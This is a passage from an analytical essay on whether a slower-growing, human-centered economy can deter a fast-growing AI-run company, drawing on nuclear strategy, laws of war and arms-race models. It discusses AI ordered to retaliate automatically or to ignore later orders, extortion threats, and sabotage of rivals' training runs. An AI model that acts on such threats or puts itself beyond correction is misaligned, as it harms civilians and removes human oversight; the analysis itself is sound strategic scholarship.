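Even when the target is lawful, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* describes a disagreement about buildings that contain both military and civilian servers. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military target and do not count damage to the civilian servers inside, while the International Committee of the Red Cross thinks an attacker should count it. If the military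 data is backed up elsewhere, destroying one copy brings only a small advantage, which justifies less harm to civilians.

Legal opinion on Iran's attacks is divided. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) considers them likely war crimes. The Just Security analysis is more cautious, because there is no public information on whether any military was using the data centers. If no military was using them or about to use them, the attacks were unlawful. The Intercept (2026) suggests that server farms may now have the same status as bomb factories, because American technology companies work so closely with the Pentagon.

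A state might try to justify a punitive attack as a reprisal, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make an enemy stop breaking the law. The treaty that binds Russia and Ukraine bans reprisals against civilian objects. Where that treaty does not apply, reprisals must meet strict conditions, according to Just Security, including a prior warning, the failure of other means and approval at a very senior level. Only the victim state may carry out a reprisal, and only against the state responsible. By these standards, Trump's threat against bridges and power plants was unlawful unless each one was already a military target. Iran also could not lawfully punish the United States by attacking Kuwait's water supply.

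A law-abiding state could still threaten an expansionist owner's weapons factories and the data centers that direct its robots. In a heavily automated economy, these might be a large part of the owner's capital, especially if the owner converted its civilian factories to war production.

### Automatic retaliation by obedient AI

Obedient AI would remove one source of doubt, since no soldier could refuse the order to retaliate. The town could also order its AI to attack the company's factories automatically if the company seized the valley, so nobody would have to make a painful decision after deterrence had failed.

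The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system of this kind, known as Dead Hand. Once someone had switched it on, it monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it gave an officer in a protected bunker the authority to launch.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more believable. They asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO not to intervene. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible and more effective than vague ones. Each of the three studies found some evidence that automation made a threat more credible or more effective, but the results were inconsistent. Automated threats also increased public support for military spending compared with vague ones, so an automated threat from the town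 might frighten the company into arming itself. The participants were reacting to an imagined aggressor, and a real owner facing a defensive threat might respond differently.

An obedient AI that will retaliate when the town council orders it to will also stop when the council changes its mind. The owner may therefore expect the council to cancel the order as soon as the valley falls. The council could rule that out only by telling the AI to ignore all later orders, which would leave nobody able to correct a mistake.

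False alarms are a serious danger. In 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, did not pass the warning on because he believed it was false. If an automatic system has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in 20 years is about 18 percent. If both sides have such systems, the chance is about 33 percent. A capable AI might recognize false alarms better than Petrov could, but there have been few real attacks to test it on. Someone who wanted the town and the company to fight could also hack the system or fake an attack.

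The town could reduce the danger by making the AI wait 48 hours, attack a single target first or obey a cancellation approved by most of the council. But each safeguard would also give the owner more reason to hope the town would back down. American bombers in the Cold War had a similar safeguard. They flew to holding points outside Soviet territory and returned home unless they received an explicit order to attack, so a communications failure could not start a war. But an enemy able to jam the signal could have prevented retaliation.

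Automatic retaliation also fits poorly with the law, which requires an attacker to judge each target by the circumstances at the time. A factory that made drones when the town wrote its orders might be making medical equipment when the AI carries them out. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) warns that the speed and opacity of military AI may weaken the human judgment that lawful attacks require.

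The order deters the owner only if the owner knows about it and believes it. The town could let the company's inspectors read the AI's instructions and test a copy in simulated attacks. The inspectors would still need to know that the same AI controlled the real drones and that no other system could overrule it. A thorough inspection might also show the company how to disable the system.

Even perfect verification might not favor the town. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents that can read each other's source code and finds no obvious winner. The victim might commit to never giving in, which would make a threat pointless, but the threatener might just as plausibly commit to carrying it out. The essay also mentions an argument that the side worse at prediction has an advantage. If the company's AI could predict the town council perfectly, the council would only have to decide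 to retaliate for the company to know the threat was real.

### Deterrence and extortion

An owner could use the same commitment devices to make demands. The company might order its AI to poison the town's reservoir unless the town handed over the valley. *Factors of extortion scenarios* defines extortion as threatening to make someone worse off than they would be by default unless they hand over resources. Retaliation also harms the other side, but only in response to an uncooperative or harmful act, so the company can avoid it without handing anything over, by leaving the town alone.

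The two sides may disagree about the default. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that Iran only had to stop shooting at American ships to save its tankers, which sounds like deterrence. But the United States had attacked Iran first and was blockading its ports, so Iran could describe its attacks as retaliation. Preparations can be equally ambiguous, because the town could also use drones it bought for deterrence to extort money from the company.

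Retaliating can be worthwhile even after deterrence has failed, because it builds a reputation for responding to attacks. Suppose the town has lost a valley worth 100, and each time it gives way there is a 60 percent chance of another demand of the same size. If it keeps giving way, its expected future losses are 150, so it is better off retaliating if it would lose 120 by doing so and the demands would end. Slantchev notes that this works only if the two sides expect to deal with each other for a long time, care enough about the future and carry reputations over from one dispute to another.

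A reputation for making demands can make future threats more believable, but it also gives everyone else a reason to avoid trading with the extortionist and to join forces against it. Neighbors can live safely beside a town known for retaliating as long as they don't attack it, whereas giving in to a company known for extortion may only invite the next demand. This difference is probably why people tend to see proportionate retaliation as legitimate.

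The town can make the difference clearer by announcing in advance what would trigger retaliation, how much it would destroy and when it would stop. The town would also have to avoid using its drones to win unrelated disputes, such as one over the price of electricity.

### Restraint and allies

Moral limits make some of the town's threats less believable, but they can also bring it allies. Just Security warns that governments that stretch the definition of a military target often lose international support. Ukraine's supporters have paid attention to its choice of targets, and in 2024 an American defense official told Congress that Washington had raised with Kyiv the issue of Ukrainian attacks on critical infrastructure.

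Allies could make the threat more credible if the owner doubts that the town would retaliate. Suppose the owner sees a 30 percent chance that the town would retaliate, and a 20 percent chance that each of four neighbors would. If their decisions were independent, the chance that at least one of the five would respond would be about 71 percent. Real allies watch one another, so they might all act or all stay out, and the example of the Gulf states shows that allies may prefer restraint when their own power plants are at risk. They could still help without using force, for example by refusing to sell the company chips or sharing their electricity with the town.

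Restraint can also make the town's promises more believable. An owner deciding whether to give the valley back needs to know that its remaining factories will be safe afterward. The owner has more reason to believe this if the town has spared hospitals and kept to its announced limits than if it has attacked whatever it could reach.

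## Can a smaller economy keep a deterrent against a faster-growing one?

Even if the company's owner believes the town's threat, it could stop working as the company grows. Each year the company can outspend the town by more on guarding its factories and hunting for the town's drones. France faced a similar problem in the Cold War, when it wanted to deter the Soviet Union but could never match the Soviet arsenal.

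### Deterrence of the strong by the weak

In an article published in October 1945, two months after Hiroshima, the French admiral Raoul Castex predicted that both weak and strong nations would have atomic bombs. Weak nations might have fewer, but Castex thought numbers would matter little because each bomb was so powerful. Le Rubicon's *Défense européenne vers la fin d'une dissuasion française chimiquement pure* (2024) traces the French idea of the "equalizing power of the atom" to this article.

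General Pierre Gallois developed the idea into a theory of "deterrence of the strong by the weak". A small power can deter a stronger one, even if it couldn't win a war, by threatening more damage than conquering it would be worth to the attacker. Gallois reckoned that French bombers could destroy ten Russian cities even on pessimistic assumptions, and that France was not worth ten cities to Moscow. President Charles de Gaulle adopted the principle. Fried, in *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine*, quotes him as saying in 1963 that "deterrence is proportional to the stake".

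French planners also came to see industry as a target in its own right. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, president from 1974 to 1981, later said he had ordered plans to destroy 40 percent of Soviet economic capacity west of the Urals. According to a 1980 French parliamentary report, one reason for such a policy was that threats against the Soviet population might not deter Soviet leaders. The town has the same reason to threaten factories.

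The United States set itself a more demanding standard. Robert McNamara, its defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, wanted "assured destruction", the clear ability to destroy Soviet society even after absorbing a surprise attack. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, his department set the thresholds at 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and 50 percent of Soviet industry. The department estimated that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill 15 percent of the population and destroy 59 percent of industry, and that doubling the number would raise these figures only to 21 and 72 percent.

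McNamara's thresholds require destroying a fraction of the larger country, so the arsenal needed to meet them tends to grow with the enemy. Gallois's threshold depends on the value of the smaller country, so it does not rise just because the enemy grows. An economy that is falling behind may therefore be able to meet Gallois's threshold even when it can't meet McNamara's.

### The arithmetic of proportional deterrence

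Suppose the town has resources *R* and spends a share *s* of them on weapons. Each dollar of weapons can destroy *e* dollars of the company's capital, and a fraction *q* of the weapons survives the company's first strike and gets through its defenses. Retaliation then destroys *s* × *R* × *e* × *q*. If the company attacks to seize everything the town has, the prize is worth *R*. Retaliation at least cancels the gain when:

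*s* × *e* × *q* ≥ 1

The condition depends on neither the town's resources, *R*, nor the company's wealth. If the town spends 5 percent of its resources on weapons and each dollar of weapons destroys $100 of capital, *s* × *e* is 5, so *q*, the share of weapons that get through, must be at least 20 percent. A town worth $1 billion would have $50 million in weapons. If 20 percent of them got through, they would destroy $1 billion of the company's capital, whether the company was worth $2 billion or $200 billion.

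Under McNamara's standard for industry, the town would have to destroy half of the company's capital, and relative wealth would matter again:

| Company's wealth relative to the town's | *q* needed to cancel the prize | *q* needed to destroy half the company's capital |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20% | 10% |
| 2 times | 20% | 20% |
| 5 times | 20% | 50% |
| 10 times | 20% | 100% |
| 20 times | 20% | Impossible |

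Unequal wealth does not by itself end deterrence if Gallois was right about what an attacker weighs. Relations between nuclear powers give this some support. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80,000 Hours, 2026), an interview with two scholars associated with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Russia's nuclear weapons sharply limit what the United States can force Russia to do. North Korea resists coercion although the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times its economic strength. Neither case tests the claim well, since the United States may have little wish to conquer either country.

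### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula assumes that the prize is only the town's resources. An owner might also want to remove a future rival or gain access to unclaimed resources. With *s* × *e* at 5, the town can destroy at most five times its own wealth, even if every weapon gets through, so it cannot deter an attack for a prize worth more than that. The prize could also be smaller than *R*. If conquest would destroy half of what the town owns, *q* needs to be only 10 percent.

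The formula also assumes that the town will retaliate. If the owner sees only a 50 percent chance of that, *q* has to double to 40 percent. French leaders allowed for such doubts by raising their standard. By 1964 de Gaulle was speaking of risks out of all proportion to the benefit of conquering France.

Another assumption is that an owner dislikes losing a factory as much as it likes gaining one. A growth maximizer that counts only its total capital fits this assumption well, because it has no national pride or territorial claim that would make it value the town above its price.

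An owner that cares about its share of total capital is harder to deter. Suppose the company has 10 units of capital, the town has 1 and a third party has 10, so the company starts with 47.6 percent. If it seizes the town's unit and loses one of its own to retaliation, its share rises to 50 percent, because the town has nothing left and the third party has not grown. The town would have to destroy about 1.9 units to cancel this gain, which requires a *q* of 38 percent. With no third party, the company would own everything left.

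The same damage can frighten a country more if it has a strong rival. In 1977 the French chief of defense staff, General Guy Méry, argued that the damage France could do to either superpower would leave that superpower at a disadvantage against the other.

Finally, *e* is not constant. In the American estimates, the second 100 warheads destroyed far less industry than the first. These diminishing returns favor the weaker side, which can aim its few weapons at the most valuable targets. *e* will rise if the company grows by enlarging its existing plants, because each plant becomes worth more, but it may fall if the company spreads its capital over many small sites.

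### How growth can lower *q*

The company's wealth drops out of the formula only if it doesn't affect *q*. In practice, a richer company can buy more weapons for a first strike and more interceptors to stop whatever survives it.

American planners in the mid-1960s looked at the first of these problems by working out what a surviving weapon cost. McNamara, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, compared Minuteman II missiles, which sat in fixed silos, with Polaris missiles, which submarines carried. The costs are for ten years, in millions of dollars per thousand pounds of payload:

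| Missile | In the inventory | Working after a light attack | Working after a heavy attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman II | 4.5 | 6.9 | 62.0 |
| Polaris A-3 | 14.2 | 31.8 | 31.8 |

Dividing the first cost by each of the others gives the share of weapons that would survive an attack and work. For Minuteman, that share is 65 percent after a light attack but only 7 percent after a heavy one. For Polaris, it is 45 percent after either. Polaris cost three times as much as Minuteman to own, but about half as much per usable weapon after a heavy attack. The town should judge its drones by the cost of each one that would still work after the company's best attempt to destroy them. As the company gets richer, hidden weapons become a better buy than cheap ones in a known warehouse.

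Interceptors can reduce *q* further. Let *k* be the cost-exchange ratio, defined here as the dollars the company must spend to stop one dollar's worth of the town's weapons. If both sides spend 5 percent of their resources on this contest, and the town needs 20 percent of its weapons to get through, the deterrent holds until the company is 0.8 × *k* times as rich as the town. This calculation ignores losses in a first strike and assumes the interceptors can cover everything the company owns.

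With *k* at 10, the company would have to be eight times as rich as the town to stop every weapon. If the two started equally rich and grew at 20 and 15 percent a year, that would take about 49 years. In an automated economy, if the company reinvested everything and the town reinvested half its output, it would take seven and a half years. With *k* at 1, a company no richer than the town could stop every weapon.

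During the Cold War, missile defenses cost far more to build than to overcome. McNamara estimated that a very extensive Soviet system would cost the equivalent of $25 billion over five years. The United States could keep its assured destruction capability for about $3.4 billion over a similar period, roughly a seventh as much. That money would pay for Poseidon, a new submarine missile that carried several warheads, and for devices to help Minuteman warheads get past interceptors.

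### The case that an AI lead could break deterrence

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks AI could reverse this ratio. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) starts from an interceptor that costs $10 million and a missile that costs $1 million. If a country with an AI lead could make the interceptor for $100,000 while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million, stopping a missile would cost a tenth as much as building one, and *k* would fall from 10 to 0.1.

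This is a hundredfold fall, whereas the essay forecasts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would bring *k* only to 1, but that would still be bad for a smaller economy, because a richer opponent could then afford to stop everything the smaller one launched.

Pimpale supports the forecast with the accounts of the American rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 percent. AI could do much of this work. But even if all of it became free, production would still cost 31 to 51 percent of the original total, so rockets would be only two to three times cheaper. Making them ten times cheaper would also require cutting production costs by about 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale notes that production includes a lot of engineering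 and that some parts are expensive mainly because of design and testing. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

The essay does not assume better robots, which could lower production costs further. Its timeline may also be too cautious. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the essay, Pimpale expects AI to complete tasks lasting several days on its own in the early 2030s. By late 2026 the best models were already finishing many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

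Cheaper hardware could also help an attacker find weapons before their owner launches them. Moving submarines sometimes leave a wake on the surface that radar satellites can detect. Satellites with lasers might find submarines up to 200 meters down in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow them. Radar satellites could also track missiles on trucks. More accurate missiles would allow smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks this could reduce deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to order the strike.

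Interceptors would then have to stop only the missiles that the first strike missed. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. Pimpale imagines around 100,000 interceptors in orbit and estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead could be ready to disarm a rival in two to five years.

### Reasons to expect deterrence to survive

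Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI can make a disarming strike reliable enough to attempt. The sea covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks nearly all radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another underwater. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker has to find every submarine at the same moment. An attacker with an independent 95 percent chance of finding each of ten submarines would still have a 40 percent chance of missing at least one.

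This argument is weaker for small nuclear powers. France always keeps at least one missile submarine at sea, but in quiet times it may keep only one. An attacker with the same 95 percent chance of finding it would then fail only 5 percent of the time. The chances of finding each submarine may also not be independent, because a new kind of sensor that can find one can probably find the others.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani also think that even a 95 percent effective strike would leave an attacker facing unacceptable damage. France has about 290 warheads, according to *French nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), so about 14 would survive such a strike. A *q* of 5 percent satisfies the formula if *s* × *e* is at least 20, which is plausible for nuclear weapons because one warhead can wreck a large part of a city. It would be much harder for a town with drones to reach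 20.

An attacker would also have to trust a plan it could never rehearse against the real target. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that a president would fire hundreds of nuclear weapons because an AI system reported that it had found all of China's. They add that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, partly for moral and political reasons. Those reasons would not restrain a growth maximizer, but a patient one should still fear a small chance of losing everything.

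Goldstein and Salib (2025) take cyberattack more seriously in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*. A cyberattack might not prevent retaliation permanently, but could delay it long enough for the attacker to destroy the remaining weapons. They note that the weapons are fairly primitive and not connected to networks, so an attacker can't hack them directly, but the systems that carry launch orders may be more vulnerable.

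### Countermeasures and the time they take

A country that fears losing its deterrent has many cheap ways to raise *q*. It can hide missile trucks under netting or in tunnels, drive them faster and build dummy trucks. It can confuse an enemy's sensors by playing submarine recordings underwater. Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that many of these measures need no advanced technology, so a country behind in AI can still use them.

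AI can also help the side hiding its weapons. Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute, suggests that AI could insert false images into an enemy's satellite feeds or direct underwater drones that imitate submarines. He expects any decisive advantage in finding weapons to be short-lived and hard to recognize at the time.

Decoys could also offset much of the defender's savings from cheaper interceptors. If a $1 million missile releases nine cheap decoys that the defender can't tell from the warhead, the defender needs ten interceptors. At $100,000 each, they cost $1 million, which brings *k* back to about 1. The outcome depends on whether AI improves decoys faster than it improves the sensors that distinguish them from warheads.

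The weaker side could also build more weapons, which Pimpale lists as its most obvious option. In March 2026 France announced its first increase in warheads since 1992 and stopped disclosing how many it has. But if *k* is 0.1, an opponent can cancel every $1 million that a country adds to its arsenal by spending only $100,000.

Pimpale's other two options are to reduce the AI gap and to negotiate. The trailing country could disrupt the leading country's chip supply or sabotage its training runs, but this would only work before the leader had trained the systems that mattered. Attacks on data centers would probably start a war. A treaty could limit interceptors or satellites, though the leader would have little reason to sign one that mainly helped its rival.

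Whether the weaker side can keep a deterrent depends heavily on how fast it can adapt. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, by Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expected to finish it in 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take ten years. If Pimpale's estimate of two to five years is right, an opponent could make such a system obsolete before it was ready. But netting and decoys take much less time, and the leader's own armed forces would also need time to test and adopt new weapons. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast AI progress could still create dangerous periods of vulnerability.

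Generous and colleagues consider it safer to prepare many different means of retaliation than to perfect one. A single breakthrough is less likely to defeat all of them. But this is expensive for a small economy. If the town divides its 5 percent equally among three kinds of weapon and the company learns to stop two, 60 percent of the third must get through to do the same damage.

Some countermeasures would endanger everyone. Goldstein and Salib mention giving more people the authority to launch, automatic retaliation, and a hidden stockpile that a desperate state would detonate on its own territory to ruin the climate. Interceptors could not stop the detonation, because the weapons would not have to reach the enemy.

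### What the deterrent would not protect

A secure deterrent protects only what its owner would plausibly risk a war to keep. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the survival of the United States. They expect that a country far ahead in AI could win proxy wars even against a nuclear power's allies.

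If the town has a reliable deterrent, the company may leave it alone and take every unclaimed mine, river and launch site instead. After 50 years, the town would have about 11 percent of their combined capital if the two started equal and the town grew 15 percent a year while the company grew 20 percent. Its people would be safe, but they would have little say over anything beyond the town.

### Principals without a state

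Most human-centered principals do not have nuclear weapons, and private ones have no lawful way to get them. Private principals could use drones instead, which might discourage the seizure of a pumping station but would be unlikely to stop a much richer owner that wanted a whole town. In the earlier example, $7 million worth of drones threatened a $1 billion data center. If they destroyed it, *e* would be about 140, more than the formula needs. But the town could not hide its drones at sea, so the company could watch a few warehouses and strike them first, and cheap interceptors could stop many of the drones that survived.

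Private weapons may become more powerful. Generous and colleagues find that AI so far does not seem to let individuals or small groups threaten a nation's survival, but they warn that this may only reflect the current state of the technology. A town that acquired such weapons would also alarm its own government. Rehman notes that knightly orders, mercenary companies and the East India Company once held serious military power, and that states tolerated some of these rivals but absorbed or destroyed others.

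Relying on a state is more realistic. A government with working courts and police could stop the company from taking the valley, so the town wouldn't need its own deterrent. If the company were foreign, or stronger than the local government, the town would need a state that could deter the company.

States without nuclear weapons already depend on others in this way, and they have reason to worry. De Gaulle doubted that the United States would risk its own cities to protect France. Hoell (2026) describes a current crisis in nuclear guarantees and considers the case for "second centers of decision", meaning allies with nuclear weapons of their own. An adversary might be able to frighten one nuclear-armed ally into staying out of a war but not two. However, arming more allies could seriously damage the agreements that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. France has offered several European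 countries joint exercises and closer consultation, but it has given them no formal guarantee, and its president alone would decide whether to use French nuclear weapons.

State protection could also favor the company. Rehman notes that the United States has never declared which private AI facilities its nuclear forces would protect, and suggests publicly declaring some laboratories off limits. A government would have most reason to protect the companies that contributed most to its economy and armed forces. If it protected an expansionist owner's data centers, the town could no longer threaten them without confronting a nuclear power.

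## Is mutual deterrence between unequal economies stable?

Deterrence is stable only if both sides prefer waiting to attacking, so a deterrent that works today may still be unstable. Suppose the town and the company each have enough drones to destroy half of the other's capital. If the drones stand in open fields, whoever strikes first can destroy the other side's drones and escape retaliation. Even if the drones are well hidden, the town may expect the company's defenses to make its own drones useless within five years, and decide to use them while they still work.

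### How many weapons must survive

The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito studied when two armed rivals can both safely hold off attacking. *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race* (Brito and Intriligator, 1974) describes a missile war with equations for what each side has left. A country uses up missiles by firing them and loses more when enemy missiles hit its launch sites, and its casualties depend on how many missiles the enemy aims at its cities. *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence* (Kugler and Zagare, 1990) explains that in the pair's later work, each side has a level of damage it would not accept in return for starting a war. Deterrence is mutual when each side could still do that much damage to the other after absorbing a first strike.

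A simplified version of this condition shows what it means for unequal rivals. Let the town have *T* missiles and the company *C*. In a first strike, each company missile destroys *f* of the town's missiles on average. Each surviving town missile does *v* units of damage, and the company would not accept a loss of *D*. The town deters the company if:

*v* × (*T* − *f* × *C*) ≥ *D*

Reversing the roles gives the condition for the company to deter the town. If *f* is one half, *v* is 1 and *D* is 100 for both sides, mutual deterrence requires the following numbers:

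| Company's missiles | Fewest missiles the town needs | Most the town can have before the company stops deterring it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | None |
| 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 400 | 300 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 1,800 |

*Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?* (Intriligator and Brito, 1984) concludes that an arms race may lead to peace and a disarming race to war, depending on where the two sides start and finish. For example, if each side has 100 missiles and a first strike would leave the other with 50, too few to deter, both are tempted to strike first. Building up to 400 each would remove that temptation, and disarming from 400 to 100 would bring it back.

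The table also shows that the two arsenals need not be equal. The town can deter a company with 1,000 missiles by keeping 600. But it needs another missile for every two the company adds, which a slower-growing economy cannot keep up forever. Hiding the missiles helps much more than buying more. If hiding them lowered *f* to 0.05, the town could deter a company with 10,000 missiles by keeping the same 600. If *f* were 1 or more on both sides, as it could be when one missile carries several warheads, mutual deterrence would be impossible with arsenals of any size, because each side would need at least 100 missiles more than the other.

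These conclusions depend on the model's assumptions. Thomas Mayer changed the conditions for deterrence and attack and reached different results in some cases. Intriligator and Brito agreed in *Mayer's Alternative to the I-B Model* (1986) that changing the assumptions can change the results dramatically. Kugler and Zagare object that the Soviet Union did not attack China while China's nuclear force was still small, which they think the model can at best explain as luck.

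Kugler and Zagare instead expect war to be most likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the leading power or has just passed it. Even then, only half of the recorded transitions among major powers led to a major war. On this view, the town and the company are most likely to fight in the early years, while they are still close to equal and the town might resist the company's demands. Later, the town would probably give in.

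### Fear of a first strike

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon compares rivals in this position to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Fearon points out that without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't make the promise credible, because the victim of a successful attack may not survive to punish it.

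How bad this gets depends on the size of the first-strike advantage. Suppose the town and the company are dividing 100 units, war destroys a quarter of them, and whoever strikes first wins 70 percent of the time. Striking first is then worth 52.5 to each side (70 percent of the remaining 75). Each side would need at least 52.5 to keep the peace, which is impossible with only 100 to divide. If striking first won only 60 percent of the time, it would be worth 45, and any division that gave each side at least 45 would hold.

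Fearon doubts that such an extreme first-strike advantage has caused many wars. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, yet their countries had been at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often makes other disputes harder to settle, because it leaves fewer agreements that both sides would keep.

The threat of a long war may not prevent surprise attacks either. Leventoğlu and Slantchev's *The Armed Peace* models war as a series of battles in which the two sides can make peace at any point. Both want to settle as soon as possible, so neither can credibly threaten to fight for long after a surprise attack. An attacker can therefore expect smaller losses, and mutual deterrence fails.

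Fear can also cause a war that neither side wants. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008) models two groups that repeatedly choose between peace and attack. When both know exactly how much peace is worth, they can sustain it if each values permanent peace at least as much as a successful surprise attack. In that case, more weapons always make peace easier to sustain, because they make war worse for both groups.

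The result changes if each side has slightly different information about the value of peace. Neither can then be sure what the other will do, so each also considers how much worse it would be to suffer a surprise attack than to be fighting already. For two equally armed sides, peace survives only if:

Value of peace − value of striking first > value of both attacking − value of suffering a first strike

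The following invented figures, with permanent peace worth 100 to each side, show how more weapons can first undermine peace and then restore it:

| Weapons on each side | Striking first | Both attacking | Suffering a first strike | Left side of the condition | Right side | Does peace last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 80 | 35 | 20 | 20 | 15 | Yes |
| Moderate | 75 | 32 | 5 | 25 | 27 | No |
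| Extremely destructive | 10 | 7 | 5 | 90 | 2 | Yes |

Moderate weapons are dangerous here because they hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than the attacker. Chassang and Padró i Miquel give semi-automatic guns as a likely example and nuclear weapons as an example of the last row. The nuclear result requires that, once both arsenals are huge, it hardly matters who attacked first. The town's drones are probably closer to the guns, because they could do serious harm but a surprise attack could destroy most of them.

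Inequality can make peace easier in this model. A much stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack, and a much weaker side gains little by launching one. Suppose peace is again worth 100 to each side. For the stronger side, striking first is worth 90, attacking at the same time as the other side is worth 88, and being struck first is worth 85. For the weaker side, the same outcomes are worth 10, 6 and 5. If the other side is about to attack, attacking at the same time rather than waiting gains the stronger side only 3 and the weaker side only 1, so neither has much reason to attack out of fear.

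However, the weaker side must keep enough weapons to make conquest unattractive. If it disarmed and a first strike became worth 105 to the stronger side, the stronger side would attack out of greed. The model also assumes that arsenals are fixed, that peace is worth the same to both sides every year and that the two sides cannot bargain. It therefore leaves out the town's main worry, that the company keeps growing.

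### Fear of decline

A side that expects to get weaker may attack even if it doesn't fear a surprise attack. Suppose there are 100 units to divide, and the town has a 40 percent chance of winning a war today. War would destroy a quarter of the total, so fighting now is worth 30 to the town (40 percent of 75). In a few years, its chance of winning will have fallen to about 13 percent, and fighting will be worth only about 10. If the company sets the terms, it can then offer the town 10, and the town will have to accept. The town therefore does better by attacking now, unless the company can commit to giving it at least 30.

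War is wasteful for both sides. The company expects 45 from it (60 percent of 75), so a lasting deal that gave the town anything between 30 and 55 would leave neither side worse off than fighting. The company might sincerely offer 35, but the town knows the company will later be able to cut this to 10 without starting a war.

This is the commitment problem in Fearon's account of preventive war. The weaker side may attack even when both sides agree about their relative strength and understand each other's motives perfectly, because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger. In 1914 German leaders were willing to risk a wider war partly because they expected Russia to keep getting stronger. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise.

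In the example, the town wants to protect people, yet it is the side with the reason to start the war. The company's owner can work this out and may strike first to prevent the town's attack. A deterrent that will soon expire can therefore be more dangerous to both sides than one that will last.

The result depends on who sets the terms. In the version in *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006), the declining side makes the offers. With the same figures, the company would later accept 65, which is what war would be worth to it, and the town would keep 35. The town would then do better under peace than by fighting for 30. For patient rivals in this version, war is certain only if the fall in the declining side's chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction of the total that survives a war, exceeds the fraction that war destroys. If war destroys a quarter of the total, that chance has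 to fall by more than 33 percentage points at once.

Ordinary growth is much slower than that. Suppose the two sides start with equal capital, and the town's chance of winning equals its share of their combined capital. If the company grows at 20 percent a year and the town at 15, the town's chance falls by about one percentage point in the first year. In an automated economy where the company doubles every year and the town reinvests half its output, the town's chance falls by about seven points. By Powell's condition, even this faster decline would cause a war only if the war destroyed less than 7 percent of the total.

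That could happen if the town had a cheap way to cripple the company. A breakthrough, such as the mass-produced interceptors Pimpale imagines, could also shift the balance by far more than seven points in a year. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large, rapid economic shifts between states exceedingly rare, but their evidence comes from economies that took decades to do what an automated economy might do in a few years.

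Powell describes another reason to attack, which doesn't require any decline: victory would free a side from spending resources on deterrence. Suppose each side has 50 units but must spend 5 on weapons to deter the other, so peace is worth 45 to each. If one side had a 60 percent chance of winning a war that destroyed a fifth of the total, fighting would be worth 48 to it (60 percent of the remaining 80), because the winner would take everything left and no longer need the weapons. A growth maximizer might find this tempting, since robots on guard duty can't build factories.

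### Why the poorer side may fight harder

The company may grow richer without winning more from each conflict. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, observes that poorer contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones, because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting. Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, reconstructs the model behind this claim, in which each side divides its resources between producing and fighting over their joint output.

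Suppose the company has 120 units of resources and the town has 80, and each side's share of the joint product matches its share of the fighting effort. Each side then does best by putting 50 units into fighting, which is 63 percent of the town's resources but only 42 percent of the company's. They use the rest to produce 100 units together, and each gets 50. The town ends up with as much as the company because a poor producer gives up less by fighting over what others make.

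The paradox holds only if fighting is not too decisive. If the slightest advantage in weapons won everything, the company could put 81 units into fighting, more than the town owns, and take nearly all of what remained. The paradox may also fail here because the company and the town are separate groups. In the model in *The paradox of power revisited* (Cruz and Torrens, 2019), it holds for fights within a group but not between groups.

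Where the paradox holds, a poor town that arms heavily may keep the minimum deterrent that Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model requires. But the model covers only one round. A town that spent 63 percent of its resources on fighting every year would have little left for schools or new machines, and it would fall behind even faster.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

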